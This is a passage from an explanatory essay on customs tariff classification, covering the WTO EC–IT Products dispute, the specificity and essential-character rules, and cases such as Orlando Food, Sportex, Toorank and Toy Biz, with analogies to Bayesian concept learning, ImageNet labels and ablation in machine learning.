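By the time of *Kip Europe*, the same machines were part of a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In the Information Technology Agreement of December 1996, 29 governments had promised to abolish duties on computers and related products. The WTO's *European Communities and its Member States* (2010), the panel report in the dispute usually called *EC–IT Products*, explains that one attachment to the agreement listed headings of the 1996 HS and a second described products in words. The governments promised to free the products described in the second attachment from duty whether or not their headings were on the first list. The EU wrote into its commitments that the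 zero rate applied "wherever the product is classified".

Conconi and Howse (2012) write in *Panel Report on EC–IT Products* that the descriptions were partly a response to how slowly the HS is revised. They also report that the EU had insisted on leaving out consumer goods such as television sets and video cameras to protect Dutch and French television makers.

During the following decade, three of the freed products took on functions that had belonged to other goods, and the EU began to charge duty on some versions of them:

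| Product | Versions on which the EU charged duty | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat computer monitors | Those that could also show video from another source, or that had a DVI socket (a digital video connector) | 14% |
| Set-top boxes for television | Those with a hard disk or other recorder, and those that reached the internet by ISDN, wireless or Ethernet | 13.9% or 14% |
| Printers that also scan, copy or fax | Those that copied more than 12 black-and-white pages a minute | 6% |

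The EU had suspended the duty on some of the monitors, but the United States, Japan and Taiwan complained about all three products in 2008. Global exports of these products exceeded $44 billion in 2009, according to the US Trade Representative's press release *United States Wins WTO Dispute with EU on High-Tech Products* (2010).

The complainants argued that the products still matched the words of the promise and that an extra function did not exclude them. Susan Schwab, the American trade representative when the dispute began, said that very few products would qualify if governments removed tariffs only on the technology of 1996. The EU answered that a screen on which people can watch films is closer to a television than to a computer part. It argued that monitors had changed fundamentally since 1996 and that governments should negotiate to remove tariffs on new products.

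The EU had a better case than one would think from the American press release. It had made the promise as part of a bargain, on condition that televisions stayed out. If every monitor gradually gained the functions of a television, that condition would no longer have any effect, even though the EU had never agreed to drop it.

### The panel's reasoning, product by product

For monitors, the promise covered "flat panel display devices" for computers and the other products in the agreement. The WTO panel took this to mean thin screens designed to show data or signals from such products. It found no limit on screen size, refresh rate or socket type, and no requirement that the computer be the screen's only source of pictures. The panel reasoned that a government may write such limits into its promise, but a panel should not add them afterwards. It made no difference that the DVI socket came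 after the agreement. Whether screens with several functions were new did not matter much either, and the panel doubted that the idea was new, because another entry in the agreement already seemed to provide for monitors that accept signals from several sources.

The panel said in a footnote that it saw no need for an "evolutionary interpretation", in which the meaning of a term changes over time, because the ordinary meaning already covered the screens. It might have considered one only if there had been doubt. On this view, the category was already wide enough in 1996 to include the screens, much like the microscope heading in *Carl Zeiss*. Conconi and Howse describe the panel's position more strongly, writing that it called for a dynamic interpretation of the promise because technology moves so fast.

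The panel was also wary of arguments from purpose. The complainants relied on the agreement's preamble, which expresses a desire for "maximum freedom of world trade in information technology products". The panel gave this no weight in interpreting the EU's commitment because it was a wish and not an obligation. The panel also refused to take into account the drafts the EU produced from the negotiations. A small group of governments had exchanged them, and there was no evidence that the others had ever seen them, so the drafts could not show what everyone had meant. Conconi and Howse accept much of the ruling but object to the treatment of the preamble, which they think may be the part of an agreement that best reveals what its parties intended.

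The set-top boxes were harder because their description was narrower. It covered boxes "which have a communication function" and specified a device with a modem for gaining access to the internet. The EU argued that a modem converts digital signals to analogue ones and back, so boxes using ISDN, Ethernet or wireless connections did not contain one. ISDN is digital throughout, it said, and Ethernet and wireless boxes reach the internet only through a separate modem. The complainants cited technical standards to show that all these devices modulate a signal in some way. The panel declined to decide the matter on technical definitions. It found that the description emphasized what the box does, and that any built-in technology for reaching the internet and exchanging information was enough.

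The panel found that "which have" does not mean "which have only", so a hard disk for recording did not by itself exclude a box. But a box might gain so many added functions that it was no longer, in essence, a set-top box with a communication function. Customs would have to judge this from each product's characteristics. The EU had suggested that recording and playback buttons would point to a video recorder, while a keyboard and a disk for saving emails would point to communication. The United States thought it absurd to describe a device as 80% recording and 20% communication. The panel did not adopt percentages, but its test still depended on whether a product had become "more than" a set-top box with a communication function.

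For the printers, the promise referred to an HS subheading, "input or output units" of computers, so the dispute was about the HS itself. The EU followed the reasoning in *Kip Europe*. It said that where copying was as important as printing, a machine also fitted the subheading for photocopiers that reproduce an image "via an intermediate", and belonged there under the last-heading rule. The EU pointed out that "photo" comes from the Greek for light, and that a digital copier uses light twice, to scan the page and then to write the image on a drum with a laser. The complainants replied that a digital machine works from data, whereas in a true photocopier the light reflected from the page itself forms the image on the drum, and each copy needs a new exposure.

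The panel agreed with the complainants. Conconi and Howse explain that the HS material described the photocopiers' components quite precisely, including lenses and mirrors, which suggested analogue machines. The EU said that this only reflected the technology of the time, but the panel would not extend the subheading to digital machines. This removed the tie on which the EU's argument depended, because if a digital machine could not count as a photocopier for tariff purposes, it did not matter whether copying was its main function, an equal one or a minor one.

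The panel still had to consider whether these machines were units of a computer, and it held that some were, depending on their characteristics. It rejected the limit of 12 pages a minute as a test because the limit appeared nowhere in the HS notes and because specifications from several manufacturers showed that their machines copied and printed at the same speed. Speed therefore could not show whether a machine was principally a copier or a printer.

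### How far the ruling went

The EU did not appeal. The European Commission's *WT/DS377*, a summary of Taiwan's complaint, records that WTO members adopted the report on 21 September 2010 and that the EU had until 30 June 2011 to comply. AJOT's *EU accepts WTO ruling on technology goods* reports that the EU accepted some aspects of the finding and renewed its call to reform the agreement. A diplomat told the members that litigation over a few products should not distract them from negotiating over a broad range.

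The panel rejected blanket rules under which a hard disk, an Ethernet connection or a thirteenth page per minute was enough to make a product dutiable. It did not say that every product developed from a duty-free one would stay duty-free, and it expressly left open that a set-top box could become a different product. Two accounts of the decision do not quite match this holding. In a statement the USTR published on the day of the ruling, Ron Kirk, Schwab's successor, said that changes in technology "are not an excuse to apply new duties" to products in the agreement. Conconi and Howse go further and say that the decision establishes free trade in all goods developed from those on the 1996 list.

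The issue arose again over India's duties of up to 20% on mobile phones, base stations and other communications equipment. This time the EU was a complainant, along with Japan and Taiwan. India argued that it had promised only what the 1996 agreement covered, and that it had made a mistake when it accepted a version of its commitments rewritten for the 2007 edition of the HS. WTO panels largely rejected these arguments in April 2023, holding that India's obligations came from its own current list of commitments and that the older agreement did not limit them.

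India appealed the report in Japan's case in May 2023 and the one in the EU's case that December. The WTO's Appellate Body had had too few members to hear appeals since 2019, so both appeals were unresolved at the end of 2023. In the third case, India and Taiwan repeatedly postponed the decision on adopting the report, into 2024.

### What the authors listed, or what they were trying to cover

Someone applying an old category can go by its wording or by what its drafters meant to cover. Most of the tribunals in these disputes claimed to go by the wording. The *EC–IT Products* panel refused to consult the aims in the preamble and said repeatedly that the terms of the tariff commitment determined its scope. But it still had to decide whether each term referred to a function or to a particular way of performing it. It defined "modem" by the function of connecting to the internet, although engineers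 use the word for a particular kind of device. It defined "photocopying" as a particular optical process, although most office workers use the word for copying documents in general.

If the panel had treated the two words the other way round, many set-top boxes with Ethernet and many digital copiers would have been dutiable. The surrounding text gives some support for the panel's choices, since one description is mainly about access to the internet and the other about how the image reaches the paper. But that support is not strong enough for a careful importer to have relied on it in 1997.

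Interpreting a category by its purpose has a different weakness, which is that the drafters must have shared one. In 1996, some governments wanted free trade in information technology, and the EU wanted that too, but not free trade in televisions. One agreement could satisfy both while monitors and televisions were separate products. Once a single screen could do both jobs, the governments had no shared purpose to guide its classification, and either side could sincerely say that the other was defeating the point of the agreement.

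The panel dealt with this by holding a government to the general words it had used. A government that wanted to exclude screens with certain sockets or sizes could have said so, and the others could then have accepted or refused. The EU's position amounted to the opposite default, under which a product with a new function stays outside the category until the parties agree to include it. Conconi and Howse give an economic reason to prefer the panel's default: a firm deciding whether to add a function needs to know whether doing so will incur a 14% duty, and uncertainty discourages the investment. This is a good reason to have a known default but a weaker reason to choose the panel's, since a firm could also plan around a rule that always imposed the duty on new functions.

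It is fair to hold people to what they left unsaid only if they had the chance to say it. The negotiators of 1996 chose their words knowing that computers were changing quickly, so the absence of a limit in the treaty is some evidence that the parties did not want one. Someone who trains an AI system on labelled examples leaves unaddressed almost every feature that a later case might have, usually without having considered any of them. A missing counterexample in the training data may therefore mean only that nobody had yet encountered the product.

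## How does the specificity rule choose between two headings that both fit?

Zeiss's surgical microscope fitted two headings, and the court chose the one with the more specific description, as GRI 3(a), the specificity rule, requires.

The rule has an exception for mixtures, composite goods and retail sets. Headings that each describe only part of such a product count as equally specific, even if one is more precise. This exception applied to the Latvian gas and the fishing cable. *Tariff Classification* (2004), a guide for importers from US Customs and Border Protection, gives the example of a flashlight and a radio in one housing. A heading for the radio would leave out the flashlight, however exactly it described the radio, so the classifier moves on to the essential character test.

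The rule compares only headings at this stage. An electric toothbrush could be a domestic appliance with a motor (heading 8509) or a brush (heading 9603). A subheading under 9603 names toothbrushes, but the classifier has to ignore it until after choosing a heading.

### When one heading lies inside another

GRI 3(a) does not define "specific". The Explanatory Notes state that no strict test is practicable, but they give two guides. The Upper Tribunal quotes both in *Hasbro European Trading BV v HMRC* (2016), a British decision about spinning tops. First, a heading that names the goods is more specific than one that names a class. Electric shavers therefore go under heading 8510, which names them, rather than 8467, which covers hand-held tools with a motor, or 8509. Second, a description that identifies the goods more clearly is more specific. Tufted carpets made for cars are therefore classified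 as carpets rather than car accessories, and safety glass shaped for aeroplanes as safety glass rather than aircraft parts.

The shaver is the easy case. Let $A$ be the goods that fit the words "shavers with a self-contained electric motor" and $B$ the goods that fit "tools for working in the hand" with such a motor. Taken literally, $B$ includes everything in $A$, along with other goods such as electric drills. So $A \subset B$, and the shaver heading is more specific. A strong reason to prefer it is that nobody drafts a heading to go unused. If the wider heading took priority, it would do so for every electric shaver, and the shaver heading would never apply to anything.

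Inclusion can rank two headings only when one contains the other. Carpets and car accessories overlap in car carpets, but a living-room carpet is not a car accessory and a roof rack is not a carpet. Either heading could take priority without emptying the other, so the argument from the empty heading doesn't help. A legal note in the British tariff's *Chapter notes* extends "carpets" to articles that have the characteristics of textile floor coverings but are intended for other purposes. This confirms that a car carpet fits the carpet heading, but it doesn't show that "carpet" is more specific than "car accessory". The ranking in the Explanatory Notes must therefore be based on something other than inclusion.

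### Canned tomatoes at 7.5% or 100%

The usual American test for choosing between two headings that both fit comes from *Orlando Food Corp. v. United States*, a 1998 Federal Circuit decision reprinted by FindLaw. Orlando imported cans of about 60% whole peeled tomatoes and 40% tomato purée, with salt, citric acid and basil. Nestlé bought them to make tomato sauces. The duty would be 100% under heading 2002, "tomatoes prepared or preserved", but 7.5% under heading 2103, "sauces and preparations therefor".

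The judges found that both headings fitted. The contents were still tomatoes despite a little seasoning, and nobody had suggested any use for them except as a base for sauce. Neither heading contains the other, since some preserved tomatoes are not meant for sauce and some sauce preparations contain no tomato.

Under the court's test, the more specific heading is the one whose requirements are "more difficult to satisfy" and which describes the article with the greatest accuracy and certainty. When one heading falls entirely within the other, the narrower one is more specific, because anything that meets the narrower description also meets the wider one. When the headings only overlap, a judge has to compare their requirements. The court reasoned that making a preparation for a sauce necessarily involves some processing or added ingredients, while preserving tomatoes takes only minimal processing.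 The sauce heading was harder to satisfy, and therefore more specific. The court did not weigh accuracy separately in its opinion.

The court also gave two fallback arguments. First, under an American rule of thumb, a heading that describes goods by their use is generally more specific than one that names them, and "preparations" for sauces describes a use. Second, if neither heading had been more specific, the last-heading rule would still have chosen 2103, the importer's heading, over 2002.

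The test's weakness is that it doesn't specify what to compare. The judges compared processing. If they had compared ingredients, heading 2002 would have looked more demanding, because it admits only tomatoes, whereas a sauce preparation can be made from almost anything edible.

This is plainer in a later case from the US Court of International Trade, *Mondiv, Div. of Lassonde Specialties Inc. v. United States* (2018). Customs had classified jars of artichoke antipasto and green olive tapenade as prepared vegetables, with duties of 14.9% and 11.2%. The importer said they were sauces, and brought salsa, relish, pesto, hummus and bean dip to the hearing in support. Judge Choe-Groves broke the vegetable heading into five conditions: the right kind of vegetable, prepared or preserved, without vinegar, not frozen, and not preserved in sugar. A sauce had to be a liquid or semisolid mixture that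 adds flavour to food. The products fitted both headings, but she held that the sauce heading was harder to satisfy even though it had fewer conditions, for much the same reason as in *Orlando Food*. Counting conditions would be a poor test, since some, such as "not frozen", are easy to meet. But without a count, the result depends on which heading the judge thinks is more difficult to satisfy.

### A toy or an article for a game

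The British spinning tops were Beyblades. A child launches one with a rip cord into a bowl-shaped arena, and the last top still spinning wins. Hasbro sold the arenas separately, and the dispute was only about the tops. According to the Court of Appeal's *Hasbro European Trading BV v HMRC* (2018), the duty on them was 4.7% if they were "other toys" under heading 9503, and zero if they were "articles for … table or parlour games" under heading 9504.

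The Upper Tribunal chose toys in 2016, mainly because the Explanatory Note to heading 9503 lists spinning tops. Hasbro's lawyer objected that the heading itself doesn't mention them and that GRI 3(a) compares headings. The tribunal answered that the rule compares what the headings cover, not just their wording.

The tribunal also considered how the case would come out without the note. Hasbro argued that "toy" was the broader term, because people of any age can use a toy, indoors or out, with or without rules, whereas an article for a parlour game has to suit an indoor game with rules. The tribunal accepted that a heading is more specific if it covers a narrower range of goods, and called the arguments "finely balanced", but it still preferred "toy". It said that "toy" is a name, while "articles" for games is a class. A Beyblade is also a toy in both its intended use and its other characteristics,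 but an article for a game only in its intended use.

Other bodies had ranked the same two headings in the opposite order. In 1996 a British tribunal found that "article for a table or parlour game" was the most specific description of an electronic learning pad. A French customs commission chose the game heading for Beyblades themselves, though partly because of a legal note that Hasbro did not rely on in Britain. Hasbro appealed the 2016 British decision to the Court of Appeal.

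The tribunal's reasoning also conflicts with the American rule of thumb. It chose a name over a description by use, while the court in *Orlando Food* did the reverse. Had the two courts swapped approaches, the tops might well have entered duty-free and the tomatoes been charged 100% duty. Each approach captures something people mean by "specific". A required use narrows the range of goods, and an officer can tell from a name what the object is. GRI 3(a) does not establish which matters more when the two favor different headings.

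Judges can also decline to rank the headings. In *Sportex* (1988), which concerned a sheet of resin, carbon fibre and glass fibre, the Court of Justice of the European Union found both headings general in scope and then considered essential character. Unsurprisingly, users included "most specific" among the troublesome terms they reported to the WCO for an interim report, *The Exploratory Study on a Possible Strategic Review of the Harmonized System*.

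### A preference that grows with the examples

Models of how people learn concepts contain a similar preference, with a number attached. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths set it out in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001) and call it the size principle. Suppose someone has a set of whole numbers from 1 to 100 in mind and gives examples from it: 60, then 20, 90 and 40. The set might be the multiples of 10, of which there are 10, or the even numbers, of which there are 50. If the speaker picks at random from the set, repeats allowed, the probability of any particular series of $n$ examples is

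$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

where $|h|$ is the size of the candidate set $h$ and every example belongs to it. Each example therefore favours the smaller set by another factor of 50/10, or 5.

| Examples | Factor in favour of multiples of 10 | Their probability, if both sets were equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 83% |
| 2 | 25 | 96% |
| 3 | 125 | 99.2% |
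| 4 | 625 | 99.8% |

A speaker who meant the even numbers could have said 34 or 78, so four multiples of 10 in a row would be quite a coincidence. The preference for the multiples of 10 is not absolute. If the learner initially thought the even numbers ten times as likely, the even numbers would still be favored by two to one after one example, but the multiples of 10 would be favored by five to two after the second. A single 34 would rule out the multiples of 10.

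The size principle favours the smaller set, so it can rank two overlapping sets even when neither contains the other. Among the numbers 1 to 100, 50 are even and 20 are multiples of 5, so an example that is both, such as 20, favours multiples of 5 by a factor of 2.5. Hasbro's argument about the breadth of "toy" was an informal version of this. But the principle requires counting the members of each set. Whether there are more toys than articles for games may depend on whether one counts designs, units sold or value, and the HS does not specify which to use.

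The reason behind the principle doesn't carry over to customs either, because it assumes that the speaker chooses examples from the category. If numbers turn up for unrelated reasons and someone only labels each one as in or out, both hypotheses predict the labels equally well, so their size doesn't matter. A can of tomatoes arrives at a port because Nestlé wants sauce, not because somebody drew it at random from heading 2103, so the thousandth can gives no more reason to choose that heading than the first. The officer is choosing between two categories already known to fit, not guessing which one someone had in mind.

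How people collected the training examples therefore matters for an AI system. If they searched for pictures of huskies, the absence of other dogs is evidence of what "husky" means only because they chose the pictures for that label. If they labelled whatever passed a street camera, a run of huskies may be better evidence of which dogs are common on that street than of what the word means.

### Penguins and Quakers

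GRI 3(a) more closely resembles a principle in non-monotonic logic, the study of reasoning in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, birds normally fly, but penguins, which are birds, normally don't. A reasoner told only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin. The default about penguins takes precedence because penguins are a subset of birds, regardless of how many other birds fly. The justification is the same as for shavers, that if the general default took precedence, the specific one would never have any effect.

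The standard hard case for a specificity rule is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, the two generalizations give opposite answers about Nixon, and specificity cannot choose between them because neither group contains the other. A cautious reasoning system draws no conclusion, while a bolder one adopts either answer and reasons from there. In tariff classification, when GRI 3(a) cannot rank the headings, classifiers move on to the next test.

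Some default reasoning also lets the more specific rule prevail when one category falls mostly, but not entirely, inside another. In another textbook example, adults normally have jobs, high-school dropouts normally do not, and dropouts are normally adults. The default about dropouts prevails even though a few dropouts are under age. Similarly, a barber's clippers are hardly a domestic appliance, so heading 8510 isn't strictly inside 8509, but it is close enough for it to be sensible to rank 8510 as more specific. For Beyblades, this near-inclusion would help Hasbro if most articles for table games were toys and few toys were articles for table games. But heading 9504 also covers billiards and casino tables, so even near-inclusion is debatable.

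### Who divided the list

All these comparisons take the categories as given, so the result can depend on how finely the drafters divided each part of the list. Electric shavers and electric toothbrushes are much alike, but shavers have their own heading, while toothbrushes have only a subheading under brushes. An electric shaver therefore goes under the heading that names it rather than the general one for domestic appliances. For an electric toothbrush, the choice is between that general heading and the one for brushes.

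The Harmonized System divides some kinds of goods more finely than others. According to the WCO's interim report, updates depend on someone submitting a proposal, so some provisions change far more often than others. Chemicals and fish have so many subdivisions that some areas are running out of six-digit codes. A narrow category may exist because a government wanted to tax or count those goods, which is not evidence that its description captures what matters about a new product.

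One defence of the rule is that a tariff exists to serve such interests. If governments gave shavers their own heading, classifying shavers there respects the governments' decision. This argument is convincing for goods the drafters had in mind, but much less so for an invention that happens to match a narrow description. Exact wording can also outlive its usefulness. The report mentions a subheading for portable computers of up to 10 kg, a limit that was meant to distinguish them from desktop machines but no longer does so reliably.

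Comparing only headings prevents a government from moving a product into a different heading just by naming it in the digits it adds to the tariff code. It does not correct for the fact that the headings divide some kinds of goods more finely than others.

The HS drafters set aside the specificity rule in Chapter 29, which covers organic chemicals. A note to the chapter assigns anything that fits several of its headings to the last of them. The report acknowledges that this can give counter-intuitive results when an earlier heading describes the chemical better. The drafters presumably accepted such results because one molecule can belong to several chemical classes, none of which contains the others, and chemists would otherwise have to argue about which class was the most specific.

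Lists of labels for AI systems are uneven too. ImageNet is a collection of photographs used to train and compare image classifiers, and about 120 of the 1,000 labels in its best-known version are dog breeds. If a classifier always chose the narrowest plausible label, it would have dozens of breeds to pick from for an unfamiliar animal that looked somewhat like a dog. The number of breeds reflects what the researchers wanted to test rather than anything about the animal.

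## What gives a mixed product its essential character?

GRI 3(b) applies when the specificity rule does not determine how to classify a mixture, composite good or retail set. The classifier identifies the material or component that gives the product its essential character, then classifies the whole product as if it consisted of that part alone. The articles in a set must belong in different headings, serve one need or activity together, and come ready for sale without repacking. They can reach customs in separate packages. In a 2016 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a shared package as only one piece of evidence that goods belong together.

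GRI 3(b) does not define essential character. According to the Explanatory Notes, the deciding factor varies with the kind of goods. It may be the nature of the material or component, its bulk, quantity, weight or value, or its role in the use of the goods. The notes give these factors only as examples and do not specify how much each should count.

*Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States*, a 2002 decision about toy figures, recounts an earlier dispute over shower curtain sets. Each set had a textile outer curtain, a plastic liner and plastic hooks. Customs classified the sets by the textile curtain, using the last-heading rule, GRI 3(c). In 1996 the Court of International Trade classified them by the plastic liner instead, largely because the liner keeps the water in, which is what people buy a shower curtain for. The government objected that a legal note excludes textiles from the plastics chapter.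 The court answered that GRI 3(b) is a legal fiction under which the whole set counts as plastic, and an appeals court affirmed.

### Taking one component away

European judges often identify the decisive component with a removal test, as the European Court of Justice did in *Sportex GmbH & Co. v Oberfinanzdirektion Hamburg* (1988). The goods were sheets for making tubes. By weight they were 42% carbon fibre, 36% epoxy resin and 22% glass fibre, and the resin completely surrounded the fibres. Sportex wanted them classified under the heading for articles of stone or other mineral substances, while the Hamburg revenue office wanted a plastics heading.

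Under the removal test, a court considers whether the product would keep its characteristic properties without one of its constituents. The judges took flexibility to be this product's characteristic property, and nobody disputed that tubing made of the two fibres would lose it without the resin. They therefore classified the sheets as plastic, although the carbon fibre weighed more than the resin. They also relied on an Explanatory Note that keeps plastic sheeting in the plastics chapter even if it is reinforced with a mesh of metal or glass fibre.

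The judges did not apply the test to the carbon fibre. Without it, the sheets would presumably lose much of their strength and stiffness. If the judges had named stiffness as the characteristic property, the same test could well have pointed to the carbon. The note they relied on mentions metal and glass but not carbon. So the result depended on their choice of flexibility, which they did not explain in the judgment.

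In *Schenker* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union repeated the removal test from *Sportex* without using it. A logistics company had put tobacco into temporary storage in Hungary in 2011. The documents described it as unstemmed tobacco, but customs experts found that it was smoking tobacco, and the authorities imposed a penalty. Some of its components could count as tobacco waste, which has a different heading from smoking tobacco. The Court also repeated the list of factors, but it decided the case on whether the tobacco was ready to smoke without further industrial processing. This is a sensible way to tell the two headings apart, but it doesn't involve removing or comparing components.

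### Drinks that no longer taste of fruit

Drinks that mix fermented and distilled alcohol raised the question of how much quantity should count. Fermented drinks such as cider belong in heading 2206 and spirits in heading 2208. In the Netherlands, this classification determined whether the higher excise duty on distilled alcohol applied.

*Siebrand* (2009) concerned fermented drinks to which the maker had added distilled alcohol, water, sugar syrup, flavourings and colourings, and in some cases cream. According to the Danish tax ministry's notice *Skrivelse om Ændring af praksis som følge af sag C-150/08, Siebrand*, the European judges put these drinks in heading 2208 because they no longer tasted, smelled or looked like a drink made from a particular fruit or other natural product. Denmark changed its practice to match.

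The Dutch Supreme Court was still unsure how to apply *Siebrand*. Lexgo's *The never ending talks on the classification of alcoholic beverages* explains that the court understood the judgment to involve several criteria: the drink's taste, smell and appearance, its intended use, and the amounts of distilled and fermented alcohol. The court was unsure whether a drink had to meet all of them to count as a spirit, or whether the amounts of alcohol mattered most.

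The drink in the Dutch case, *Toorank* (2016), was a close case on quantity because it contained only slightly more fermented alcohol than distilled alcohol. Its base, Ferm Fruit, was a fermented apple concentrate with 16% alcohol, which the maker had filtered until its colour, smell and taste were neutral. The maker then added sugar, flavourings, other ingredients and distilled alcohol, for a final strength of 13.4%. Distilled alcohol made up no more than 49% of the alcohol in the drink.

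The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the proportion of each alcohol is only one of several criteria under GRI 3(b), but held that GRI 3(b) did not apply to this drink. The drink had the sensory properties of products in heading 2208, not those of fermented drinks, so the court classified it there. Ferm Fruit by itself also belonged in 2208, because purification had removed the properties of a fermented drink and left those of ethyl alcohol.

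This result is reasonable, because if the fermented base had already become something like a spirit, both kinds of alcohol supported the same heading, leaving little to weigh. But the Dutch judges had wanted to know how much each criterion counts, and they learned only that a majority share is not enough.

### The removal test and ablation

AI researchers use much the same method, called ablation, on neural networks. They disable one part of a trained network, for example by fixing its output at zero or its average value, then run the same inputs again and measure how much the results change. They can also remove part of the input. If an image classifier stops labeling a photo "wolf" when they paint out the snow, the label depended on the snow.

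The researchers can remove a part and test the network on thousands of inputs, whereas the judges in *Sportex* only had to imagine a tube without resin. But the researchers also have to choose which property to measure and what to put in place of the missing part. A network with one part fixed at zero may fail only because the other parts never received a zero from it during training. In that case, the failure is weak evidence of what the part normally does.

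A product's essential character is also hard to identify when its components work together. Two examples are a two-part glue, which comes as a tube of resin and a tube of hardener, and a pocket calculator that can run on either a solar cell or a battery.

| Components left | Does the glue set? | Does the calculator run in daylight? |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| Only the resin, or only the solar cell | No | Yes |
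| Only the hardener, or only the battery | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Let $v$ be 1 if the product works and 0 if it does not. The removal test gives component $i$ the score

$$r_i = v(\text{all components}) - v(\text{all components except } i)$$

The glue's two tubes each score 1, so each appears wholly responsible. The calculator's two power sources each score 0, so neither appears to matter, although the calculator needs one of them. The scores total 2 for the glue and 0 for the calculator, even though each product has only one working property to explain.

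The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit by adding the components one at a time and averaging each component's contribution over every possible order. With the glue, whichever tube is added second gets all the credit, so each tube averages ½. With the calculator, whichever power source is added first gets all the credit, so each again averages ½. The shares now add up to 1, but a classifier who needs a single heading has only confirmed a tie. The European judges were in this position with the fishing cable.

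A researcher does not need a single answer. If a network's output depends on two parts together, the researcher can disable them separately and jointly and report that joint dependence. Even in customs law, a finding of joint dependence can be useful under a different rule. In a case about mechanical assemblies for video recorders, the European Court of Justice held that a recorder's essential character lies in the combination of its mechanical and electronic components. The court had to decide whether the mechanical part alone could count as an unfinished recorder, and this finding meant that it could not. If the court had instead had to decide which of the two parts gave a complete recorder its character, the same finding would not have favored either one.

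However, the judges sometimes find that one part gives a product its essential character even when the product needs several parts. *VauDe Sport GmbH and Co KG v Oberfinanzdirektion Koblenz* (2001) concerned a carrier for taking a child on an adult's back, with an aluminium frame and a textile seat. The carrier needs both the seat to hold the child and the frame to support the seat, but the court classified it by its textile parts. In *Turbon International GmbH v Oberfinanzdirektion Koblenz* (2002), it classified a printer cartridge by the ink, although the printer cannot use the ink without the cartridge.

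Both results make sense if the court chose the part that the other parts serve. The casing is there to deliver the ink, and the frame is there to hold up the seat. This test rules out more parts than the removal test does, because a casing can be necessary and still be subordinate. But it doesn't settle cases like the *Sportex* sheets, where one could say that the fibres were there to reinforce the resin or that the resin was there to hold the fibres.

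### The X-Men at customs

In the American litigation over Toy Biz's figures, nobody gave reasons for choosing a component. In 1993 and 1994 the company imported plastic and metal figures of characters from Marvel comics, including the X-Men, Spider-Man's enemies and the Fantastic Four. Customs classified them as "dolls representing only human beings", which carried a duty of 12%. Toy Biz said they were toys representing animals or non-human creatures, which carried a duty of 6.8%.

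The Court of International Trade issued four opinions. In 2000 it declined to decide whether the figures were human, because the parties disagreed about the facts. In 2001 it rejected an argument that some of the figures were tin soldiers, which the Explanatory Notes list as toys. *Are the X-Men Human?* (2011), a post on the law and comics blog Law and the Multiverse, reports the 2001 decision as a ruling that the Silver Samurai figure was a doll. But the figure's classification was not final, and the last opinion put it among the other toys.

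The 2002 opinion was about the essential character of three figures, Cyclops, Magneto and Wolverine, each about seven and a half inches tall with a small slide projector in the chest. Pressing a button on the figure's back projected scenes from a film disk onto a wall. Toy Biz argued that even if the figures represented humans, the projector took them out of the doll heading.

The government replied that the figures were simply dolls, since the Explanatory Notes allow dolls to contain mechanisms. Ridgway held that this covered only mechanisms that make a doll more lifelike, such as moving eyes or a voice. "Clearly, human beings do not project film images from their chests," she wrote. She also rejected Toy Biz's argument that the figures were "more than" dolls. That argument had succeeded for the storybook dolls of 1986, but an appeals court had since decided that the General Rules of Interpretation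 replaced it. A product with a substantial extra component now had to be classified under GRI 3.

Specificity could not decide the classification, because the doll heading described only the figure and the other candidates described only the projector, so the decision depended on essential character. Customs had ruled in 1995 that the figure gave the product its essential character, but had not explained why. The parties had hardly addressed the question, since the government was relying on GRI 1 and Toy Biz on GRI 3(a). Ridgway had samples of similar figures and could have decided for herself, but she thought this unwise without evidence and argument from the parties, and left the question for further proceedings.

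Those proceedings never answered that question. Barzilay (2003), in *Toy Biz, Inc. v. United States*, took up the earlier question of whether the figures represented humans. She read "only" as "exclusively" and held that to represent a human means more than to resemble one. Her main reason was that the Explanatory Notes put angels, robots, devils and monsters among the other toys even when their physical features are predominantly human. If resemblance were enough, such a toy would fit both headings, although the second was meant for toys that the first left out.

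On this reading, a single non-human feature could keep a figure out of the doll heading. Wolverine had claws that came out from under the skin, and Dr. Octopus had four tentacles. Barzilay also considered that the public knew the X-Men as mutants and that Toy Biz sold them as such. This mattered for Longshot, who looked like a young man with long blond hair but whose packaging described "amazing agility and incredible luck".

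Some figures were harder to classify. Kingpin, one of Spider-Man's enemies, was a large man in a suit who had no superhuman powers. Barzilay found that his small head, huge body and large hands, together with the Spider-Man story, were enough to make the figure a toy. She called Mole Man "truly a close call". The sample in court had purple hair, but pictures on other packages seemed to show it as brown. She refused to consider the hair because otherwise the result would depend on which sample a judge saw.

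Once the figures were out of the doll heading, Barzilay classified the projectors as other toys too. She said that GRI 3 was not pertinent, since a toy could not be both a doll and an "other toy". Ridgway had rejected a similar argument for the projectors because one product can have a component from each heading. The two positions are compatible if Barzilay meant only the figures. Toy Biz had treated the projector mechanism as a toy, so on its view both components now belonged under the same heading, and nobody had to decide which one gave the projectors their essential character.

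Barzilay did apply the essential character test to one product, Jumpsie, a battery-powered doll of a girl that jumped on a toy trampoline. Toy Biz called the combination a toy set, while Customs classified it as a doll because the doll had the greatest bulk, weight and value. Customs also considered the product without each part. Without the trampoline, there would still be a doll that could move, though it would not jump as well. Barzilay added that the trampoline would not have the same value without the doll. This comparison worked because, unlike the judges in *Sportex*, she and the officials considered removing each part, and removing one had a different effect from removing the other.

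The dispute required almost as much judgment under GRI 1 as it had under GRI 3(b). Barzilay pointed out that Customs had classified trolls as toys but an elf as a doll, and she could not see how it reconciled the two.

### 124 light fixtures

A dispute over light fixtures had a more lasting effect. Home Depot had imported 124 models that combined metal with glass, plastic or wood. The duty was 7.6% on fixtures of base metal other than brass and 3.9% on fixtures of other materials. Both sides asked for an objective, single-factor test, according to the US Court of International Trade's *Home Depot, U.S.A., Inc. v. U.S.* (2006). Home Depot wanted the court to look mainly at each fixture's visible surface, while the government wanted it to look at the structural framework and said that metal was the only indispensable material.

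The trial court rejected both proposals, though it saw the appeal of a simple test because trade benefits from rules people can rely on. After a trial in October and November 2005, it weighed the evidence for each fixture and found that 105 of the 124 belonged in the category with the lower duty.

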